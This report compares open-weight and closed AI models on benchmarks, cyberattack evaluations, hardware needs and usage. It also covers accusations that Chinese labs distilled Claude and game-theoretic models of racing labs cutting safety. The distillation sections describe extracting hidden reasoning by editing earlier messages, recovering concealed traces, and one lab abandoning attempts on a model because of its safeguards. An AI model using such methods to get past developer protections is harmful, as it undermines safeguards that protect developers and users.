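To measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones, a researcher can take its score at release on a test, or on an index that combines many tests, and count the days since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), defines this gap as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the closed model's. For example, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

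The subtraction does not measure how much closed developers have improved their models since. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 on the same index in June 2026, and the result would still have been 3.4 months even if the model had scored 90.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) applied this method to the newest models, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

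The lag thus grows by a day every day and drops when a better open-weight model comes out, so an estimate from release days will be shorter than an average over all days. Raschka's release-day figures show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

A gap in points doesn't convert to a fixed number of months, because closed models improve in jumps. On Raschka's scale, the best closed score rose by roughly 14 points in the 84 days between the releases of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It then rose by another 31 points in the 93 days to 3 December, by which time Fable 5.2 had scored 368. A 14-point gap would equal about twelve weeks of progress at the first rate and six at the second. K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days therefore doesn't imply that an open-weight model will match Fable 5.2 within 93 days.

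### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI used a more elaborate method and found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. It compared models by their scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests). Because these scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them from repeated random samples of the test results. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations.

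Five percent is a generous threshold. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier, but the score is uncertain enough that K2.6 could still count as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The gap averaged 8 points over the same period, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. OpenAI took eight and a half months, more than twice the average lag, to improve by that much from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

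In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that closed models are pulling away, because the first estimate covers almost three years and the second covers five months. The gaps in points are also hard to compare. Epoch described the earlier gap, about 7 points, as similar to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but its 2026 table puts those two models less than 3 points apart.

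Mozilla measured the lag by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It used data from METR, an organisation that times skilled people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's fit gives a lag of about 4.4 months. In the same fit, the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the closed model can handle twelve-hour tasks, the open-weight one can handle tasks of about seven hours.

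Mozilla also finds a shorter doubling time for open-weight models, 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months and then take the lead. But Mozilla itself calls the calculation simplified, which makes it weak support for this projection, and the other estimates don't show the lag shrinking so quickly.

The shortest estimate comes from Hugging Face's autumn report (2026), published on 30 November. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), leading open-weight models reached similar results to closed ones on some benchmarks two to five months later. The figures come from the composite leaderboard AI World. Hugging Face makes its money from open models, and Nvidia, which bought it in September, gains when people run them. Both companies would benefit from a small gap, but the range still includes Epoch's and Mozilla's estimates.

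### After the November releases

The closed flagship models of November 2026 were a large advance. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a gap of 18 points. On 1 September, Mozilla had found a gap of only three points between the best closed and open-weight models.

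Fable 5.2 accounts for some of this increase, but Artificial Analysis also changed the test, so the three points and the 18 points come from different versions of the index. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that laboratories can't train on most of it. Tom's Hardware says Chinese models did slightly worse on the added tests, one of which checks how often a model invents facts.

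Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. This forecast assumes that tighter chip controls and defences against distillation will slow the next Chinese models. A Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed releases for lack of chips gives it some support. Raschka's figure of about three months is better evidence of where K3.1 Pro stood on 3 December, but it isn't a forecast of when Moonshot or anyone else will match Fable 5.2.

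### The longer lag in cybersecurity

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. It reports that the open models lag by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

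The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. They ranged from work for a technically minded beginner to work for someone with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

The longer figure comes from simulated company networks that a model has to break into by itself. One of them requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. The headline range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence, because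 it has few networks and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. The networks also had no defenders.

American tests had similar results. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together, partly on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models and couldn't complete the hardest stages of an attack.

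In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. That gap is at the upper end of AISI's range and longer than every general estimate except Epoch's own under its stricter test.

The main estimates are easier to compare in a table:

| Who measured | What they compared | Date or period | Lag |
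|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Combined index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Combined index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter test |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hugging Face | Composite leaderboard | November 2026 | 2 to 5 months |
| Raschka | Combined index, Kimi K3.1 Pro only | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| AISI | Cyberattack tasks and simulated networks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
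| Barry | Cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### Training for the test

When a laboratory trains its model for well-known benchmarks, the model's scores rise faster than its general ability. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers haven't seen, and says a plausible reason is that open-weight developers train harder for the public ones. If so, an index of public benchmarks understates how far open models lag behind closed ones.

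Poor results on private tests can have other causes, though. Many researchers test large open-weight models through an outside host, which may run a compressed copy that performs worse than the original.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a benchmark that few laboratories are likely to have trained for, in which models look at photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones, nearly twice the lag on the general index. The benchmark has only 60 photographs of three pieces of furniture, so the result is limited evidence.

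The gap also varies a great deal by type of work. According to Mozilla's comparison, which relies mostly on companies' own tests, Kimi K3 was ahead of its closed rivals at building web pages but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work. Under the usual Elo formula, that means Fable 5's answer would beat Kimi K3's about 63% of the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro was much further behind at finding several facts hidden in a very long text, where it found 41% of them and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89%.

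What matters to a business is the lag on its own work, which may be zero. Dheeraj Pandey, chief executive of the software company DevRev, says in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) that his company gets almost the same accuracy on business tasks from open and closed models, measured on a benchmark that DevRev wrote itself. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) goes further, claiming that nobody did economically valuable work with R1 in 2025, but that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the programming jobs that made Anthropic rich.

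All these comparisons leave out closed models that the public can't use. Raschka points out that developers may reach a given score months before they release a model, and Epoch adds that they sometimes hold back their best models altogether. Open-weight models are therefore further behind the best existing models than these comparisons show.

### What it takes to run the weights

At 4 bits (half a byte) each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters need 1.4 terabytes of fast memory. The published files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes. A good graphics card for a home computer has 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory, so K3 would need about fifty of them.

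Four bits per weight is already a compressed format. Many developers train with 16 bits per weight, which would take four times as much memory, and then round the weights, which loses some quality. The table estimates the memory other open-weight models need at 4 bits per weight. Actual file sizes may differ somewhat, and running a model takes extra memory for the text it is processing.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | What could hold it |
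|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.3 gigabytes | A phone |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 gigabytes | A good home graphics card |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | One 80-gigabyte data-centre chip |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 gigabytes | A server with eight such chips |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 gigabytes | At least eighteen such chips |

A user can keep the weights on a disk and read them as needed, but this is very slow for the largest models. Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters for each token, which take up 27.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each. A fast home disk reads about 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take around four seconds and a 400-token answer would take nearly half an hour.

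Home users therefore face a longer lag. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. In Mozilla's figures for September 2026, the best model that fits on one server scored ten points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best model for a single chip scored 23 points below.

People who don't own a server can pay for a hosted copy, though the host can then monitor them and close their accounts. They can avoid this by renting only the chips and loading the weights themselves. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, twenty-four chips would cost $72 an hour, which is a lot for a hobbyist but very little for a criminal gang or a hospital's research department.

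The work can be cheap too. AISI estimates that a full attempt on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, based on the developers' advertised prices for hosted use. V4-Pro, the cheapest, was also the least successful.

### Counting the users

Whether open-weight models are already more popular than closed ones depends on the measure. On OpenRouter, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese laboratories had built seven of the eight. DeepSeek also overtook Google that month in the number of text requests, after Google had led for 51 weeks. Mozilla, which compiled these figures, warns that they cover only traffic sent through OpenRouter. They leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic and laboratories that run DeepSeek on their own servers.

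Token counts also measure the volume of use rather than the number of users. One programmer who leaves an AI agent running overnight can use more tokens than thousands of people asking for recipes. Gillin reports that the open-weight share of tokens at Vercel, which hosts websites and runs a similar gateway for developers, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. That is a large change among developers who can switch models easily and care about price, but other customers may not have made the same shift.

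Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, including automatic requests. A company whose servers fetch a small model each time they start can generate thousands of downloads. Someone who downloads K3 once and uses it for a year generates very few, and someone who uses a hosted copy generates none. Small models therefore dominate the figures. According to news.baeke.info's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), models with under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and no model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. In December 2025, five Qwen3 models with at most 8 billion parameters had more downloads than all the models that Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* tracks from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax.

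daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5%. That lead is much smaller than the Chinese lead on OpenRouter. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Alibaba also says that other developers have made more than 300,000 models from Qwen, compared with about 170,000 in Hugging Face's autumn report. Alibaba's totals may include other websites, so they aren't safe to compare with Hugging Face's.

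The Lowy Institute's 81% share for American models counts app downloads, so it is weak evidence of what businesses build with. Mozilla surveyed developers and found that 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach a finished product, and the most common complaint was the cost of computing.

Tokens are probably the most useful of these measures for a company setting prices, since customers pay for them. None of the measures tracks misuse well, because a dangerous user may need only one copy of a model and may leave no record.

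### What a few months give defenders

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. A bank with access to the best closed model can use it to find and fix weaknesses in its own systems before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. Closed releases also show what open-weight models may soon be able to do. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If the usual lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match them between August and November.

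AISI cautions that it can't predict this from its estimate, because the closed models it used for comparison came out before the jump. Barry's result suggests that in October the best open-weight model had at most just reached the level of that spring's closed models. Defenders may have had somewhat more time than AISI's range implied, but no one could have guaranteed that in April.

The lag also helps only those who have access to the closed model. A small clinic is unlikely to be among the vetted organisations that get the strongest cybersecurity models. It depends on its software suppliers to find the flaws, and then has to install the updates on machines it can't easily switch off.

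Open-weight models can help defenders as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its use of GLM-5.2 is at least a real example of defensive use. Papadatos's objection seems right for organisations without a security team, which would have trouble using any model this way.

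Attackers don't always need to wait for the next open-weight model either. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox security fixes before most users receive the update, and an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier, but Epoch reported in October 2026 that it had turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to produce. Mozilla would protect its users better here by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them than by counting on open models to fall further behind.

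## Can a closed developer stop rivals from copying its model?

A closed developer can keep its weights private, but customers who buy access still receive the model's answers, and a rival can train its own model on them. The developer can make this kind of copying slower, more expensive and easier to detect, but nobody seems to have found a way to prevent it while still selling to the general public.

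### How abilities leave a closed developer

Rivals can learn some of what a developer knows by reading the papers its researchers publish. Employees who change jobs also take their experience with them, which is usually legal unless they take files too. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Anyone who stole the weights would have the complete model.

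A successful product also shows rivals what is possible. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, other laboratories learned that it was worth training a model to reason at length before answering, even though OpenAI kept the details to itself. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which works in a similar way.

It is hard to tell how much DeepSeek built R1 by following OpenAI's example and how much by training on OpenAI's outputs. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

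### What distillation transfers

Distillation starts with a set of questions. A stronger model, the teacher, answers them, and a laboratory uses the questions and answers to train another model, the student. For a question x and an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher chose. L is small when the student would probably have given the same answer.

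Some APIs return token probabilities or reasoning traces along with the answer, and *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) lists both among the outputs that can give away a developer's advantage. Suppose a teacher model, asked about a patient's chest pain, gives a 60% probability to "heart" and 30% to "lung", and answers "heart". A student model trained on the probabilities learns that "lung" was a serious alternative, which it couldn't learn from the text alone. A reasoning trace is the working that a model writes before it answers, and it helps a student model much as a worked solution helps a person learning algebra. The teacher can also write practice problems for the student and grade its answers.

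The laboratory doesn't receive the teacher's weights, training data or methods. It also needs a student model that already writes and reasons fairly well, because the teacher's answers are a small part of what a large model learns from. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot over three months of 2026. At an illustrative 2,000 tokens each, those exchanges would total 46 billion tokens. In *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, gives 20 trillion tokens, over 400 times as many, as an example of the size of a training set. The exchanges can still matter a good deal, because laboratories use such data late in training, when they teach a model to write software or carry out long tasks.

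The student also needs computing power. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argues that distillation is becoming less important because results near the frontier depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the successful attempts. This takes enormous computing power, the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports, relaying TechCrunch.

*Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026) measured the benefit of copying on a narrow task. Five closed models scored 10,000 documents on how well each would hold readers' attention, and the researchers trained other models, called students, on those scores alone. A student with 8 billion parameters kept about 90% of the five models' combined advantage over the study's baseline and did as well as the best of the five. A student with 150 million parameters kept 63%. Tripling the training data barely helped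 a simpler model, so the choice of student mattered more than extra data.

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) reported less success on three reasoning tasks, including arithmetic and counting objects. The teacher model outscored the student models by 26 to 29 points on each task, but distillation didn't reliably improve the students on any of them.

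Nobody seems to have published a similar measurement for a model near the frontier. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than Chinese laboratories had collected. It gives no figures and has an interest in the answer.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly went through resellers. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from IP addresses and account data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. None of the three had responded when TechInformed covered the accusation.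 Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that month.

In September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the company accused seven laboratories and reported far larger numbers:

| Laboratory | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
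| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Z.ai | Not accused | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No count |

The counts don't show how much training data the laboratories obtained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their models' work. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and Anthropic gives no number for those.

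Anthropic describes its evidence but hasn't published the account records, so outsiders can't verify much of the attribution. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations in a joint advisory on 8 September, which named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies also say that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data acquired this way.

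The advisory makes the general accusation more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on information from the American companies. The agencies say only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is much weaker than saying the government ordered them. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

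The best-known accusation concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot unveiled the model, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop it. TAG24's *White House accuses Chinese AI startup of stealing Anthropic model* reports that he also accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation and using restricted Nvidia chips.

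Kratsios published no evidence. A day earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but the Treasury didn't explain what the watermarks were. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence.

Huang had denied on 21 July that Moonshot made K3 by distilling existing models. He credited a more efficient training algorithm and two changes to the model's design. After Kratsios's post, Moonshot employee Randy Xia noted that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, as 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports. Braden Hancock, co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, also thought there hadn't been enough time. China's Foreign Ministry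 attributed the country's AI progress to "self-reliance", according to Gokce's *China says AI progress driven by ‘self-reliance’* (2026).

The timing makes it very unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, but it doesn't rule out a smaller contribution. Two weeks is too short to do the initial training of such a large model but might be enough to fine-tune one that was nearly finished. Moonshot may have had slightly more time than Xia assumed, because Fable 5 had been available briefly before its shutdown in June. Moonshot could also have been using older Claude models for months.

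K3 sometimes identified itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that it did so in a significant share of the answers he analysed, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This suggests that Moonshot's training data contained text from Claude. But people post Claude's answers all over the internet, so Moonshot may have collected them unintentionally. The finding also doesn't show which Claude model wrote them or how much they helped.

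Anthropic's September account supports only part of what Kratsios said. The company says Moonshot trained on Claude's reasoning, but the forwarded requests it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus, a different line of Claude models from Fable. The only laboratory it describes as targeting Fable is Z.ai, which wanted the model's cybersecurity abilities and gave up because of its safeguards.

Moonshot therefore probably learned something from Claude, but there is still no public proof that it distilled Fable for K3. The claim that distillation explains K3's performance is weaker, and even Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a critic of K3's release, rejected it.

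### What the defences cost honest customers

Developers try to identify the accounts that distillers use. Anthropic asks some users to prove their identity if they appear to be reselling Claude or using it from a country the company doesn't serve. It has also tightened checks on accounts in its education, security research and start-up programmes, because fraudsters used these most often. Since April, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about copying attempts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

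Automatic detection will also flag some honest customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of the distillers but wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It will flag 4,750 distillers and 9,950 honest customers. A student who is flagged and can't produce the right documents may lose her account even though she hasn't copied anything.

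Developers can also reveal less of a model's reasoning. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training, but a hospital that wants to check why the model recommended a drug also gets only the summary. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing the messages before Claude's reasoning. Distillers had used such edits to extract the hidden reasoning, but honest programmers may also want to edit earlier messages, for instance to shorten a long conversation.

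The American agencies suggest a more troubling defence, in which a developer subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that an ordinary customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. This objection is strong, especially if the customer uses the model for medical or legal work. A customer whose account was banned by mistake would at least know that something was wrong.

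It is unclear how well these measures work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* describes defences as at an early stage and finds that their apparent effectiveness depends on how many queries and prompts researchers assume the attacker has. A defence that stops a small start-up may not stop a laboratory with thousands of accounts. Anthropic says that several laboratories found ways to recover reasoning it had hidden.

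Restricting access seems to work better. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it offers only to selected organisations. But a developer that restricted every model this way would give up most of its customers.

### What copying does to release decisions

Copying reduces the return on training a frontier model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $150 million a month until a rival offers something similar for much less. With a ten-month lead, the developer takes in $1.5 billion and makes a profit. If distillation cuts the lead to five months, the developer takes in $750 million and loses money. An imperfect copy can still shorten the lead. Kratsios wrote in April that foreign copies fall short of the originals' full capabilities but sell for less (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal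 US AI technology*, 2026).

A developer that expects copying might keep its best model for internal use and sell only smaller ones trained from it. It might also sell the model only to vetted customers, or delay a public release. The restrictions on Mythos aren't good evidence that developers already do this to prevent copying, because its cybersecurity and biology abilities are reason enough to restrict it.

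The same fear could lead a developer to release a model sooner. Anthropic says that when it launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If rivals will copy a model soon after its release anyway, the developer has a reason to be first to market and sell as much as possible before they finish. Copying makes frontier models less profitable, but it could either delay or hasten their release.

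Ball argues that open-weight models also reduce the commercial return on frontier models, and he called K3 a "decelerationist" force. Huang answered in 聯合新聞網's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* that Moonshot publishes its core techniques and will keep releasing open models. That may help other researchers, but it doesn't address Ball's point about returns. So far, the loss hasn't been large enough to deter investors, who valued Anthropic at $965 billion three months after it made its first accusations.

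Copying also gives closed developers a commercial reason to ask for restrictions. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls, because laboratories need advanced chips to copy at scale. It also argues that distilled models lose the safeguards against misuse. This concern is reasonable, since a distilled model can learn to write software from another model without learning which requests to refuse. But Anthropic would benefit from limits on its cheaper competitors even if their models were safe.

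### Is it wrong to learn from another company's model?

Critics of the accusations reply that distillation is common. Anthropic itself calls the technique legitimate, and American laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Elon Musk has said his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok and that the approach is widespread. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) argues that distillation lets start-ups and universities build competitive models without large computing clusters. Closed developers also trained on other people's writing, often without permission, as Anthropic's copyright settlement showed.

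This is a good reply to the claim that learning from a model's answers is itself theft. But it does not excuse forwarding customers' conversations to another company without telling them, or using stolen credit cards and false identities, which would be wrong whatever the laboratories did with the answers. According to Anthropic, the requests that DeepSeek forwarded included working passwords for a Russian government database. If so, the Chinese laboratories' own customers are among those with the most reason to complain.

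## Does openness make an AI race faster or more dangerous?

Publishing a model, or the research behind it, helps slower laboratories catch up, and the leaders may then hurry to stay ahead. Publishing can also make a lead less profitable, which gives all laboratories less reason to hurry. Theorists have made a good case for each effect. Which one is stronger depends mostly on what developers publish and how soon, and nobody has measured the combined effect on real laboratories.

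### A leader's room to pause

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) gives the best-known argument that openness makes a race more dangerous. If every laboratory has the same algorithms and source code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A laboratory that finishes a very powerful system first may need another six months to build and test controls for it. It can take that time if it is a year ahead, but if it is only a month ahead, it would be overtaken, perhaps by a less careful one. With so short a lead, it could also lose its position by adopting a safety measure that makes the system slower or weaker. Having more laboratories near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate controls.

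Bostrom expects openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of research. If a single laboratory decides to publish more, it probably speeds research up a little, because others waste less time repeating its work. A law or custom that made every laboratory publish might slow research down. Companies pay for research partly because they expect to profit from being the only ones with the result, so some would invest less.

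One advantage of closer competition is that it makes it harder for one company to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom accepts the point but worries that many independent powers would find it harder to agree on limits. If engineering a dangerous microbe became much cheaper than defending against it, each extra group with the technology would raise the chance that somebody releases one.

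He therefore judges each kind of openness separately. Sharing safety techniques seems clearly good to him, and being open about a project's goals and who controls it seems good on the whole. Outsiders who can examine a system may notice dangers that its builders have convinced themselves aren't there. News about what a laboratory's systems can do helps governments prepare but may alarm rivals. He worries most about sharing source code and scientific ideas, but he thinks publishing them long before advanced AI arrives may do little harm, because the ideas would have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could start open and close later, although rivals then couldn't rely on its promise to share.

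Much of this argument concerns a different kind of openness from that of 2026. Bostrom means the prompt release of code, algorithms and ideas, whereas a company that downloads Kimi K3's weights gets a strong model but doesn't learn from them how to train a better one. Laboratories with the same methods may also differ widely in what they can build if some have many more chips. Shared methods alone wouldn't close the American lead in computing power, so leading American laboratories could probably pause for longer than the argument suggests before Chinese rivals caught up, though their American rivals would catch up much sooner.

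### What rivals know about each other

A published model also shows competitors how capable its developer is. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) study how such knowledge affects a race between n teams. Each team receives a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first advanced AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

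A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. The e stands for enmity and measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. A small µ means the teams have similar skill, so one of them can gain a lot by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. They all choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. It stops cutting when the two are equal:

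se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, adding teams or enmity makes them less safe.

When all capabilities are public, the teams base their decisions on the gap Δ between the two most capable teams. The leader cuts its safety just enough that the runner-up wouldn't gain by cutting its own safety to overtake. The leader's safety level is then Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e, so a leader with a wide lead is more careful than one with a narrow lead.

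With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows both. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and still 42% if everyone knows both. Keeping capabilities secret from rivals is therefore safer in a bitter race, but it can be more dangerous in a friendlier one where cutting corners on safety gives a large advantage. The risk is lowest in both examples when no team knows even its own capability, but a laboratory can hardly avoid knowing that.

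The 2013 model makes two extreme assumptions, that the smallest advantage wins the race outright and that only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) vary how much small leads matter. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. They also find that information can reduce or increase the danger, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close have more reason to cut corners. In practice, a company with a slightly better AI model doesn't win the whole market, so the danger from information is probably smaller than the 2013 formulas imply.

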